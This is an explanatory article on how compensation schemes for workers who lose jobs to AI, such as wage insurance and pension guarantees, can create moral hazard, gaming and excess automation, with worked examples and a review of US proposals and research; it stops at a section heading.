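# Perverse incentives in compensation schemes for AI-displaced workers

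## Payments proposed for workers who lose jobs to AI

Compensation schemes for AI-displaced workers pay people part of what they lose when artificial intelligence takes over their work. A displaced worker loses a job because the work is no longer wanted, not because they quit or were fired for misconduct. A scheme creates a perverse incentive when it rewards someone for causing, faking or increasing the loss it is meant to compensate.

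The next few paragraphs use the example of an invented worker, a 56-year-old claims processor who earns $60,000 a year at an American insurance company. After 20 years there, she loses her job when the company hands its claims to an AI system. The sums are also invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for real people.

Severance pay is money an employer pays a worker on dismissal, and it usually rises with years of service. If a company gives one week's pay for each year, a worker who earns about $1,150 a week and is dismissed after 20 years receives about $23,000. US federal law does not require employers to pay severance.

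A pension guarantee pays a worker nothing when she is dismissed. Suppose her employer has promised her $1,200 a month from the age of 65. As long as the company and its pension fund stay solvent, the fund pays the full amount. If the company goes bankrupt when the fund holds only 70 cents for each dollar it owes, the fund can cover $840 a month, and the guarantee adds the other $360. That $360 comes mostly from premiums that other employers pay.

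Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the gap between a worker's old wage and a lower new one. If a worker loses a $60,000 job and finds another at $40,000, a government-funded scheme that covers half the gap for two years pays her $10,000 a year. If she finds no job, the scheme pays her nothing.

Windfall sharing gives people a claim on unusually large AI profits, through shares, dividends or an earmarked tax. A worker who lost her job to AI might get a dividend of $1,000 a year, at the expense of the AI companies' shareholders. Her neighbour, who kept his job, would get the same $1,000, and neither would get anything in a year without profits.

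A payment's trigger is the event that makes it due, and different people can influence each trigger. The employer decides whom to dismiss and what reason to record. Its owners and managers also decide how much to put into the pension fund in the years before a bankruptcy. The worker has considerable control over which new job she takes and at what wage. An AI company cannot create profits at will, but it can choose where and when to report them.

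Most displaced Americans would receive a fifth payment, unemployment insurance, before any of these. States run the program, and employers fund it through payroll taxes. It replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time, commonly up to 26 weeks. Much of the new legislation builds on it.

### How many jobs AI has taken so far

Job losses to AI are hard to see in the national figures. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) put US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, with 6.9 million people out of work.

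Employers' own announcements of job cuts look more dramatic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find new work, counts the cuts that US employers announce. It counted 75,321 in November, up 71% on October, though the total for the year so far, 692,510, was 41% below the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Companies blamed AI for 28% of the November cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The firm counted 142,393 cuts for the year that employers attributed to AI, up 160% on a year earlier, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. Consumer-goods makers and insurers, like technology companies, now name AI as the reason.

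The figure of 142,393 equals about 2% of the number of people now unemployed, and it counts planned cuts. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so many of the people affected still have their jobs. Employers also choose what reason to give for each cut. Nobody checks that reason, and no benefit currently depends on it.

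The better evidence of harm concerns people who never got hired. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, cites two studies in which entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had weaker employment growth than others (Anthropic 2026). A 23-year-old who has never been hired has no years of service, no promised pension and no previous wage to insure. Of the four payments above, only a profit share would reach such a person.

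The proposed schemes mostly prepare for job losses that have not yet happened. AI systems are improving fast, so low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence about unemployment in 2028.

### Who proposes what

Two American programmes have the longest records with payments of this kind. One is the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a federal agency that Congress created in 1974 to insure private defined-benefit pensions, in which the employer promises the amount in advance. When an employer fails and its pension fund is short, PBGC takes over the plan and pays the pensioners up to a legal limit. Steelmakers and airlines have left it with shortfalls of billions of dollars.

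Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which dates from 1962, gave workers displaced by imports retraining and longer income support, and gave some older workers wage insurance. Officials first had to certify that trade had caused the job loss. They stopped certifying new groups of workers in July 2022, when the programme's legal authority ran out.

Anthropic's plan is the broadest of the newer ones. Its *Economic Policy Framework*, from June 2026, sorts policies into three tiers by how bad conditions get, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. Tier 1 assumes about 5% unemployment, with workers changing jobs faster than usual. For this tier, Anthropic proposes wage insurance, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them, and investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. It concedes that the accounts would grow too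 slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon, and that the tax credits can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud.

Tier 2 begins at about 10% unemployment. Unemployment benefits would then last longer automatically, in every state at once, and people who had used them up could draw a monthly payment for basic needs. At this level Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement, provided they bind every firm. Tier 3 covers unemployment above any historical peak. Benefits would move gradually towards a common floor, since it becomes hard to justify paying people in proportion to a wage they last earned years ago. Anthropic lists taxes on AI use, public investment funds and a universal basic income as candidates for this tier but has not yet endorsed any of them. It has an obvious interest in the outcome, and it says it is willing to pay its "fair share".

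US Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", which would draw on new taxes on large technology companies. The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has a bill with a similar figure, but a state cap could reduce what workers receive. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), the weekly benefit would be at least 75% of the worker's average weekly pay in her best recent quarter, or the state's maximum benefit if that is lower. The claims processor earned $15,000 a quarter, or about $1,154 a week, and 75% of that is $865. But the state could set its maximum as low as two-thirds of its average weekly wage. If that average is $1,200, the maximum can be $800, which would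 replace 69% of her pay. Someone on twice her salary would get the same $800, or about 35% of their pay.

*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that under Wyden's bill, benefits could also last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, and people displaced by technological change could draw up to 26 extra weeks of "Transition Wages" while they retrained. A separate jobseeker's allowance would cover gig workers and others outside the ordinary system (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Blake thought the bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee.

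Representative Greg Casar of Texas has proposed funding jobs instead of cash payments. His bill, which he described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), would tax large AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment and use the revenue to create jobs in areas such as house-building and elder care.

Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington, proposes federal wage insurance in *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026). The insurance would pay workers over a certain age who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI part of the difference between their old and new wages. The plan gives the example of a 56-year-old but doesn't specify the age limit or the share of the difference to be paid. Because AI must be the cause, someone would have to decide, case by case, why a job disappeared.

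Several of these plans rely on the unemployment rate, which may be a poor measure of the damage. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios for the US economy without assigning them probabilities. In the harshest, AI permanently removes 6% of workers from employment, but the unemployment rate rises by only two percentage points because most of those people stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed. Starting from today's 4.0%, the rate would reach about 6%, too low to trigger either Anthropic's second tier or Wyden's 52 weeks. Anthropic also advises governments to watch labour force participation and wages, but it gives no thresholds for them.

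### Terms from insurance

All of these schemes are insurance in some form, and insurers have long had names for the ways in which cover changes conduct.

Moral hazard is a change in behaviour that makes a loss more likely or larger because someone else will bear part of it. A driver with full cover on a rental car will, without lying or breaking any rule, park it in a tight street where he would never leave his own. Similarly, an employer has less reason to fully fund its pensions when someone else guarantees them.

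Adverse selection occurs when the people who take up an offer are mostly those who cost the payer most. If wage insurance were voluntary and sold at a flat price, workers who had already heard rumours of an AI system would sign up first, their claims would push up the price, and people in safe jobs would leave. A scheme funded by general taxation avoids this because nobody can opt out of paying.

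The usual remedy for moral hazard is coinsurance, which leaves part of a loss with the insured party. A health plan that pays 80% of a bill leaves 20% with the patient, who then has a reason to ask whether a scan is necessary. Wage insurance that covers half the gap between old and new wages works the same way. Suppose the claims processor can choose between new jobs at $40,000 and $45,000. With the payment added, the first brings her $50,000 a year and the second $52,500, so the better-paid job is still worth taking. If the scheme covered the whole gap, both would bring her $60,000 and she would have no financial reason to prefer either. The drawback of coinsurance is that she also bears half the loss when only one job was on offer and she could have done nothing about it.

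### Three ways the payments go wrong

A payment can reward a firm's failure. An insurance company that is short of cash might have to choose between topping up its pension fund and paying a dividend. If it pays the dividend and survives, it will have to fill the pension shortfall later, but if it fails, a pension guarantee funded by other employers' premiums covers most of the shortfall and the shareholders keep the dividend. The dividend therefore becomes more attractive as the company nears bankruptcy.

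Gaming means staging or mislabelling the event that triggers payment. Suppose a worker whose job went to AI gets 26 more weeks of benefit than one whose employer simply lost customers. The employer fills in the form, and ticking the AI box costs it nothing and pleases the worker it is dismissing. If the real cause was lost customers, neither has a reason to say so. The 28% figure for November dates from a time when the AI label brought no extra money, and it would probably rise if the label did. The two sides could also agree to record a planned retirement as a dismissal.

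Obstruction arises where workers can delay or block a new technology to extract payment from those who would gain from it, which economists call hold-up. For example, a union that can close a port can demand payment before it allows automated cranes. The payment then depends on how much a delay would cost the employer, which may have little to do with how much the workers stand to lose. A claims processor whose work a computer can take over in an afternoon cannot delay the change and would get nothing this way.

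Fear of abuse can also leave people with real losses uncompensated, because every test that screens out false claims also rejects some true ones. A worker may have to prove that AI caused her dismissal, for example, when her former employer holds the evidence. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids the question of cause by arguing for stronger support for people who lose a job "for any reason". This removes the incentive to mislabel job losses as caused by AI, but spreads the money over many more claimants.

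Waiting for certainty about AI's effects can also harm workers, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) calls the uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to help them now. Anthropic notes that states made billions of dollars in improper unemployment payments during the pandemic. But it also cites research finding that longer benefits, in that period and in the recession after 2008, did little to discourage people from looking for work, and other research finding that households cut their spending sharply once benefits ran out.

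## How compensating a loss changes behaviour before the loss

A few years before her dismissal, the claims processor still has her job but has begun to hear about AI systems. She could take a course in fraud investigation that would cost her $4,000 and cut her chance of displacement from 30% to 20%. If she loses the job, she expects to earn $20,000 a year less for three years, a loss of $60,000. Reducing the chance of that loss by ten percentage points saves her $6,000 on average, so the course is worth buying.

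Now suppose a scheme will replace half of whatever she loses. She skips the course, because it costs the same but saves her only $3,000; the scheme would have paid the other $3,000.

In general, let c be the cost of a precaution, d the amount by which it cuts the chance of displacement, L the loss, and r the share of the loss that a scheme replaces. A worker who goes by the averages takes the precaution only if

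d(1 − r)L ≥ c

With these numbers, the course is not worth buying if r is above one third. The wage insurance described earlier, which paid her half of a $20,000 gap for two years, would replace $20,000 of the $60,000, making r exactly one third.

When the scheme covers half her loss, skipping the course leaves her $1,000 better off on average but costs the scheme $3,000, so together they are $2,000 worse off.

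The threshold, 1 − c/(dL), is higher for precautions that reduce risk more per dollar. If the same $4,000 course cut her risk from 30% to 15%, she would still buy it as long as r was below 56%. As cover rises, workers therefore drop the least cost-effective precautions first, and they drop all of them only at full cover.

The formula uses the share of her loss that she expects to receive, which may be well below the share in the statute. Only about half of eligible jobless Americans claim unemployment benefits (McQuillan and Moore, 2026, *Barriers to Benefits*). If she thinks she has an even chance of collecting, a scheme that promises half of her loss is worth a quarter of it to her, and she still takes the course.

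A scheme can also restore the incentive by paying the same share of a precaution's cost as it pays of the loss. If it pays half the course fee, she compares $2,000 with $3,000 and enrols. But this works only for precautions that administrators can verify, and they can't easily check whether she has spent her evenings learning the new software.

### The employer and the school-leaver

Her employer's choices also affect her loss. Suppose the company can install the AI system now or in a year. Installing it now saves the company $12,000 on her job, while waiting gives her time to find another job, which cuts her loss by $20,000. Waiting is better for the two of them combined, but the company bears none of her loss, so it installs the system now.

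Let e be the share of her loss that the employer has to pay. The company waits only if e × $20,000 is at least $12,000, so e must be at least 60%. A scheme funded from general taxes leaves e at zero, so it helps her but does nothing to delay the installation. It may even bring the installation forward, since managers who feared bad publicity have less to fear when taxpayers compensate her. Severance pay raises e, but it can be set too high. If installing now saved $25,000, the company ought to go ahead because the saving would exceed her $20,000 loss, but a $30,000 charge for dismissing her this year would stop it.

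A 19-year-old choosing a trade faces the same calculation over a longer period. Suppose claims work pays $15,000 more than electrical work over the years she is considering, but carries a 30-percentage-point higher chance of a $60,000 loss. That extra risk costs her $18,000 on average, so she is $3,000 better off as an electrician. If a scheme replaces more than one sixth of the loss, claims work becomes the better choice, and the scheme draws her into the job where she is more likely to need compensation.

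Compensating workers displaced by AI can draw people into jobs that AI is likely to replace. A cut-off date would prevent this by limiting compensation to people already in the trade. Someone who entered claims work 20 years ago made that choice before the scheme existed, so the scheme can't have influenced it. But the cut-off works only if a 19-year-old considering claims work believes that no later government will extend the scheme to her.

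### Kaplow's case against relief

The general form of this argument comes from Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, who wrote about losses from legal changes such as tax reform and deregulation. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argued that uncertainty about government action is much like any other uncertainty. Society normally leaves markets to balance reducing risk against preserving incentives, and he thought markets would usually do this better than government relief when the losses came from legal changes too.

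Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, used floods to explain why compensating a loss changes behaviour before the loss. People who bear their own flood losses build less on land that floods. If the government pays for the damage, people build too much there because they keep the profits from dry years without bearing the losses from floods.

Private insurance also pays for damage, but the insurer charges for the risk, which government relief usually does not. If the insurer can see what the owner has built, it can raise the premium to match, and the owner can then insure fully without building too much. The same applies to the claims processor, whose fair premium for full cover would be $18,000 without the course and $12,000 with it. The $6,000 discount is more than the fee, so she would take the course even though she would lose nothing by being displaced.

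The case is harder when the insurer can't see what precautions people take. The best private policy then covers only part of the loss, say half. Kaplow argued that if the government paid that half instead, people would buy private cover on top, and its price would be too low. The extra cover makes people less careful, which raises costs for both the government and the insurer, but the premium reflects only the insurer's costs.

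Kaplow (1989), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, used a model to prove that the best amount of government relief is zero, even where private insurance is imperfect. In the model, private insurance alone can reproduce any mix of relief and private cover, so relief adds nothing that people could not have bought. Relief also distorts what they buy, because they no longer bear the full loss from their own carelessness. The paper applies the same reasoning to losses from market forces, including changes in technology, so it covers jobs lost to AI.

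Kaplow set out several conditions that the proof needs. People must expect the relief, judge their risks correctly, and be able to buy insurance against them. A worker who thinks her job is perfectly safe takes no precautions, so relief can't make her take fewer. Even for people like her, Kaplow preferred compulsory insurance with a premium paid in advance, because the premium would improve their choices even if they still misjudged the risk. If claims processors had to pay 6% of their wages for cover and electricians 1%, a 19-year-old who thought both trades perfectly safe would still have a reason to prefer electrical work.

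He also ruled out promising no relief and then paying it, since people learn from what a government does. The same reasoning counts against a policy of no relief. If AI displaced millions of workers within a few years, it's hard to imagine an elected government refusing to help them, and workers can foresee that. A government that doesn't set up a scheme with rules beforehand may end up rushing out one that has none.

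### Private cover is missing

Kaplow's proof assumes that people can buy the insurance the government doesn't provide, but they can't buy it against changes in the law. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, found no meaningful American market in insurance against new regulation, which they attributed to the difficulty of pricing it. A car insurer can learn from millions of similar drivers. There are just under a thousand significant regulations a year, and each is close to a one-off, so past cases are little help in predicting the next. AI poses a similar problem, since the number of claims processors dismissed in 2024 is a poor guide to how a new model will affect the occupation in 2028.

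Masur and Nash did not think moral hazard was the obstacle, because an insurer could promise a firm a fixed sum, such as $10 million if Congress enacts a carbon tax. The firm would keep every reason to adapt, since nothing it did would change the payment. A scheme for workers could copy this by paying every claims processor a fixed amount once employment in the occupation had fallen by a fifth. The course would still save her the full $6,000. But the scheme would pay some people who had lost nothing, and it would pay nothing to anyone displaced from an occupation that had not shrunk.

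Their evidence concerns firms and regulation, and they say insurance against economic downturns does generally exist. For workers, the better evidence is Hendren's *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (2017), which attributes the missing private market for job-loss insurance to adverse selection. One company, PayCheck Guardian, began selling job-loss cover in 2008 and stopped in 2009. Another, IncomeAssure, sold top-up cover at a price Hendren roughly estimated to be more than 500% above the average cost of claims.

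Workers know things about their own jobs that an insurer can't see. In a long-running US survey, workers over 50 estimated how likely they were to lose their jobs within a year. Their answers helped predict who did, even after Hendren allowed for industry, occupation, pay and length of service. In a second survey, households cut their food spending by 2.7% one to two years before the main earner became unemployed. Because workers who expect to lose their jobs are the most likely to buy insurance, an insurer could break even only if customers would pay at least 70% more than the average cost of claims, and probably over 300% more. Estimates of what workers would pay ranged from 16% to about 60% more than that cost.

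This weakens the case for zero relief. If private insurers can't offer cover at any price, a compulsory public scheme gives workers something they could not have bought. Adler's *Legal Transitions* lists such failures among the accepted qualifications to Kaplow's argument, and Kaplow agreed that adverse selection can justify compulsory insurance.

The same evidence also shows that workers see some job losses coming and so have a chance to act. However, Hendren estimated that about 80% of what workers learn about a coming job loss reaches them in the year before it happens. That leaves time for a short course but doesn't help someone choosing a trade at 19. The effort model is therefore more convincing about retraining than about choosing a career.

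### How much cover is worth its cost

So far the claims processor has cared only about averages. But a shareholder can spread money over 500 companies, while she has one job, and a 30% chance of losing $60,000 is worse for her than a certain bill of $18,000. The economist Martin Baily worked out in 1978 how to weigh that benefit of insurance against its effect on behaviour, and Chetty (2006), in *A general formula for the optimal level of social insurance*, showed that the result holds far more widely than Baily's own model. Unemployment benefits are at about the right level when

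γ × (fall in consumption on losing a job) ≈ ε

The right-hand side, ε, measures how strongly people respond to benefits. If ε is 0.5, raising benefits by 10% makes unemployment last 5% longer. On the left, γ measures dislike of risk. If γ is 2, someone whose consumption has fallen by 10% values an extra dollar about 20% more than before.

The formula compares what a dollar is worth to an unemployed worker with what it's worth to the employed worker who pays for her benefits. An extra dollar is worth more to the unemployed worker because she has had to cut back on spending. But the extra benefit also lengthens unemployment, so the employed worker has to pay a dollar plus ε. Benefits should rise until the extra value just covers the extra cost.

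The answer depends heavily on γ, which is hard to measure. Studies that Hendren cites put the fall in consumption at 7% to 10%. With a 10% fall and an ε of 0.5, the value in Chetty's test calculations, a γ of 2 makes the left side 0.2, which means benefits are too generous. If γ is 5, they are about right. The research that Anthropic cites, in which longer benefits did little to discourage job search, suggests a lower ε and so supports higher benefits.

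The simple form of the condition treats the chance of job loss as fixed, and Chetty leaves out how firms respond, so it counts the cost of longer job searches but not of skipped courses or earlier automation. The claims processor's case can fill part of that gap. Suppose she would earn $180,000 over the three years if she kept her job, her γ is 2, and workers like her fund the scheme through equal contributions that just cover its cost. The last column gives the certain income that she would value as highly as her risky one.

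| Share of loss replaced | Does she take the course? | Her contribution | Equivalent certain income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $0 | $159,500 |
| One third | Yes | $4,000 | $162,200 |
| Half | No | $9,000 | $160,700 |
| All | No | $18,000 | $162,000 |

Every level of cover in the table is better than none, including the two at which she skips a worthwhile course. Cover of one third is best because it removes some of the risk and still leaves her with a reason to enrol. (Because she dislikes risk, she would keep enrolling until cover reached about 39%.) Full cover comes close only because the course is the one precaution it can discourage in this example. In reality, it could also discourage her from taking other precautions and from looking for a new job after losing hers.

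### When firms automate too much

Compensation may also affect how much automation is worth having. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model a sector of N identical firms, each deciding what share of its jobs to automate with AI. Each automated job saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but further jobs get steadily harder to automate, at a rate k.

Displaced workers also spend less, including on these firms' products. The demand lost for each job is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the sector's products, and η is the share of lost income that new jobs or transfers replace. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving but loses only 1/N of this demand, and its rivals lose the rest. It therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profits is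 (s − ℓ)/k. The excess is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

In one illustration with many firms, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and they recover 30% of what they lose. The sector then automates twice as much as would maximise its profits. If workers recovered 60% instead, it would automate 1.4 times the profit-maximising amount.

Firms don't automate any less in the second case. The ratio falls because displacement now destroys less demand, so more automation is worth having. In this model, public wage insurance therefore narrows the excess without saving any jobs. Severance does lead the firm to automate less, because the firm pays it and so saves less on each job it automates.

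A universal basic income does not change the amount of excess automation, since people get it whether or not they lose a job. Neither does a tax on profits, which takes the same fraction of a firm's profit however much it automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated job, which charges a firm for the demand it takes from its rivals. With the illustration's numbers and many firms, the tax on a $60,000 job would be about $21,000. If workers recovered 60% of their losses, it would fall to $12,000.

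The result still holds when wages fall and new firms enter, but it is purely theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on λ. Insurance staff, for example, spend far less than half their pay on insurance, so for a single industry λ would be tiny and the excess close to zero. The illustration therefore makes sense only if the "sector" is most of the economy. In that case a central bank or government might offset the fall in spending, but the basic model includes neither.

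The model also takes η as given but, judging by the effort model, transfers change it. If generous payments lead workers to skip retraining, fewer of them find good new jobs, and η rises by less than it would if they retrained as before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this risk. Their tax would also give employers a reason to deny that AI had replaced anyone, whereas paying extra benefits for jobs lost to AI encourages false claims that it had. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest checking payroll and purchasing records.

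### What to ask of any scheme

Anyone judging a scheme needs to know who can influence the condition that triggers payment. No single worker can change the national unemployment rate, but an employer chooses the date of a dismissal, and the employer and worker can often agree on the reason recorded for it.

How much they gain by moving it also matters. Under half cover, the claims processor gains $1,000 by skipping the course, a temptation many people would ignore. The owners of a failing company may gain millions by leaving a pension shortfall to a guarantor.

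Finally, the worker bears a share 1 − r of the loss and the employer bears a share e. These shares need not add up to 1. If a tax-funded scheme replaces half of the claims processor's loss, she bears half and her employer bears none. Taxpayers bear the other half, but they have no say in whether she takes the course or when the company installs the system.

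## Pension insurance and the underfunded employer

Suppose the claims processor's employer has promised its 2,000 workers and pensioners benefits worth $100 million today, and its pension fund holds $70 million. If the company fails, PBGC has to cover the $30 million shortfall. The claims processor still gets her full $1,200 a month, or $14,400 a year. That is far below the legal limit, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) puts at $93,477 a year for a 65-year-old whose plan ends in 2026.

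A put option is the right to sell something at a price agreed in advance. An investor who owns a share worth $70 and a put at $100 can still sell the share for $100, which costs the seller of the option $30. The pension guarantee works in much the same way, since the failing company hands over assets worth $70 million and sheds a debt of $100 million. If L is the value of the promised pensions and A is the value of the fund, the guarantor's loss when the company fails is

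max(L − A, 0)

The guarantor pays when pension funds do badly but gets no share of any surplus.

Coronado and Liang, in *The Influence of PBGC Insurance on Pension Fund Finances*, credit this account to two theoretical papers, by William Sharpe (1976) and Jack Treynor (1977). Both showed that a firm gains the most from the guarantee by paying less into its pension fund and investing it in riskier assets.

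Without PBGC, limited liability would still protect the owners' other wealth from a failed company's pension shortfall, and the pensioners would lose the money. Workers who knew this would have a reason to watch the fund, press for contributions or ask for higher wages in return for the risk. A guarantee removes most of that reason, so neither side of the wage negotiation loses much by leaving the fund short.

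### What a skipped contribution costs the guarantor

If the company has a 5% chance of failing in the next year, the guarantee's expected cost for that year is 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million.

The $70 million includes a $10 million contribution that the company was about to make. If the company skips the payment, the shortfall grows to $40 million and the guarantor's expected cost to $2 million. The owners keep the $10 million for now and have a 5% chance of never having to pay it, so skipping the payment is worth $500,000 to them on average, at the guarantor's expense.

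The company can also swap the fund's bonds for shares. Suppose bonds would hold their value over the year, while shares are equally likely to rise or fall by 20%. After the swap, the shortfall would be $16 million or $44 million, which still averages $30 million. The swap would cost the guarantor nothing extra if the company were equally likely to fail in either case, but companies tend to fail in slumps, when shares are down too. If the chance of failure is 2% if shares rise and 8% if they fall, the expected cost rises to $1.92 million.

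| What the company does | Fund before the market moves | Expected cost to the guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in and holds bonds | $70 million | $1.50 million |
| Pays in and holds shares | $70 million | $1.92 million |
| Skips the payment and holds bonds | $60 million | $2.00 million |
| Skips the payment and holds shares | $60 million | $2.36 million |

Even a fully funded pension plan can cost the guarantor money if it holds shares. If the plan held $100 million in shares, a 20% fall would leave a $20 million shortfall, and the guarantor's expected cost would be $800,000. The company would keep the gain from a 20% rise.

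### Why solvent firms rarely use the option

Marcus (1987), in *Corporate Pension Policy and the Value of PBGC Insurance*, described a law that let a firm pass its pension debts to PBGC in return for the pension fund plus 30% of the firm's net worth. The law seemed to invite abuse because, read literally, it allowed a healthy company to hand its plan to PBGC as soon as the shortfall exceeded 30% of its net worth, and then to start a new insured plan. Almost no healthy companies did this. Nearly all the underfunded plans that ended did so when the employer went bankrupt, when PBGC's claim to 30% of its net worth was worth little or nothing.

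To find an upper limit on the guarantee's value, Marcus modelled a solvent firm that may hand over its pension plan whenever it likes, but only once. Such a firm gains by waiting, and in his base case it holds on until the assets behind the pensions (the fund plus 30% of the firm's net worth) have fallen to 61% of the pensions owed. When the assets equal the pensions owed, the option to hand over the plan is already worth 18% of that amount, or 27% if the firm lets the assets shrink by 2% a year while the pensions owed grow by 2%.

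Real firms have less freedom than this. PBGC's guarantee now applies when an employer goes out of business or shows that it can no longer afford its plan, according to PBGC's *2025 annual report*. Employers still decide how much to pay into the fund in the years before.

Employers have several reasons not to underfund their pensions and leave the debt to the insurer. The owners of a profitable company would lose far more in bankruptcy than they could gain from the pension guarantee, for example by giving up a business worth $300 million to shed a $30 million debt. Underfunding and bankruptcy also bring lawsuits, bad labour relations and interference from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation.

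Tax relief also discourages underfunding. A company can deduct its pension contributions, and the fund's investments grow untaxed, so a taxpaying company saves money by keeping the fund full. It saves most if the fund holds bonds, which would usually be taxed most heavily if the company held them directly. A company motivated by tax would therefore keep its fund full and invest it in bonds, whereas one exploiting the put option would underfund it and invest in shares.

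These restraints weaken as a company declines. A company without profits has no tax to save, and one about to fail has little future business to protect. If the theory is right, the guarantee should barely affect most employers but strongly affect the few close to bankruptcy.

### What 468 large companies did

Coronado and Liang tested this on 468 of the largest American companies, using the companies' 2003 accounts. They compared the state of each company's pension fund with its chance of defaulting within a year, as estimated by the credit-risk firm Moody's KMV. Because a large pension shortfall can itself make default more likely, they used default estimates from the year before. Only about 9% of the companies, or roughly 40, had more than a 5% chance of default.

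Companies closer to default contributed less to their pension funds. The median company contributed 23% of its shortfall that year. According to the estimates, raising a company's chance of default from 3% to 17% would cut its contribution to about zero. The fund would also cover ten percentage points less of the pensions owed, a difference of $64 million at the median plan. The effect was tiny among safe companies, as the theory predicts. Raising their chance of default from 0.2% to 1.1% cut contributions by 1.5 percentage points.

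Coronado and Liang found that companies with more spare cash flow contributed more to their pension plans, but that companies near default contributed less than others with similar spare cash flow. A shortage of cash therefore does not seem to fully explain the low contributions of troubled companies. In a separate estimate, companies whose market value was high relative to their accounting value funded their plans better, which suggests that owners with a valuable business to lose are more careful.

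The prediction about shares failed. About two-thirds of the companies kept between 60% and 75% of their pension money in shares, and those near default held no more than the rest. The companies near default might have picked riskier shares, but the data could not show this. Coronado and Liang also found no link between default risk and the one-year growth in pension debts minus the growth in assets, which also counts against the theory.

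The evidence for the tax motive was weaker. The study separated companies that clearly faced the full corporate tax rate, 59% of the sample, from those with losses to offset against tax. The full-rate companies funded their plans slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They also held about three percentage points more in shares, although the tax motive should have led them to hold less. Accounting rules may better explain why companies favoured shares. At the time, companies could subtract the high returns they expected on shares from their reported pension costs and spread any disappointing results over several years.

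There is fairly good evidence that companies near bankruptcy underfund their pensions, but weaker evidence that the PBGC guarantee is the reason. The result comes from a single year, depends heavily on a few dozen companies, and lacks a comparison with uninsured pension plans. A company that banks will no longer lend to might skip contributions to borrow from its own pension fund, even without the guarantee.

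Banking provides the missing comparison between insured and uninsured firms. Coronado and Liang cite a study by Hooks and Robinson (2002) of Texas in the 1920s, when some banks had deposit insurance and others did not. As their capital shrank, insured banks concentrated their lending more, which is riskier, while uninsured banks did not. This makes it more plausible that the pension guarantee also changed what weak companies did, although bank deposits and pensions differ in many ways.

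### What PBGC charges

Kaplow proposed to address moral hazard by charging people for the risks they take. A private insurer would charge a company more as it approached bankruptcy, or refuse to cover it. PBGC can do neither, because Congress sets its premiums and requires it to cover every eligible plan in full, however risky the employer.

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) charges a flat premium for each person in a plan and a variable premium based on the plan's underfunding. Neither premium depends on how likely the employer is to fail. The flat premium started at $1 a year and is $111 for 2026, according to PBGC's *Premium rates*. The variable premium is $52 a year for each $1,000 of underfunding, up from $9 in 2013, with a cap of $751 per person.

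Without the cap, the claims processor's employer would pay an extra $520,000 a year in premiums for skipping the $10 million contribution, until it made the payment. If the employer has a 5% chance of failing, its owners gain $500,000 on average by skipping, which the extra premium roughly offsets. If the chance is 15%, they gain $1.5 million on average, far more than the extra premium.

Sadler (2024), in *Variable rate premiums and defined benefit pension funding* (*Journal of Business Finance & Accounting*), similarly found that higher variable premiums were associated with increases in pension funding overall, but not with extra contributions at financially distressed firms. The premium thus seems to influence the employers least likely to need the guarantee. Even for those employers, the premium may not be the cause. Employers with large shortfalls owe high premiums, but funding law also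 requires them to close the shortfall, so they might have paid in more anyway.

The cap further weakens the premium as a deterrent to underfunding. For a plan with 2,000 people, the variable premium stops rising at about $1.5 million, when the shortfall reaches $28.9 million. The company in the example is already $30 million short, so skipping another $10 million in contributions adds nothing to its premium. The same is true of any plan that is short by more than about $14,400 per person. The cap protects weak employers from a bill that might put them out of business, but it also means that plans with the largest shortfalls per person pay nothing extra for further underfunding.

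The total premium can still be high. Including the flat charge, this company pays about $1.72 million a year. If its chance of failure were 0.5%, that would be more than eleven times the guarantee's expected cost of $150,000. If the chance were 15%, the expected cost would be $4.5 million, and the premium would cover less than half of it.

### A large surplus and a shrinking system

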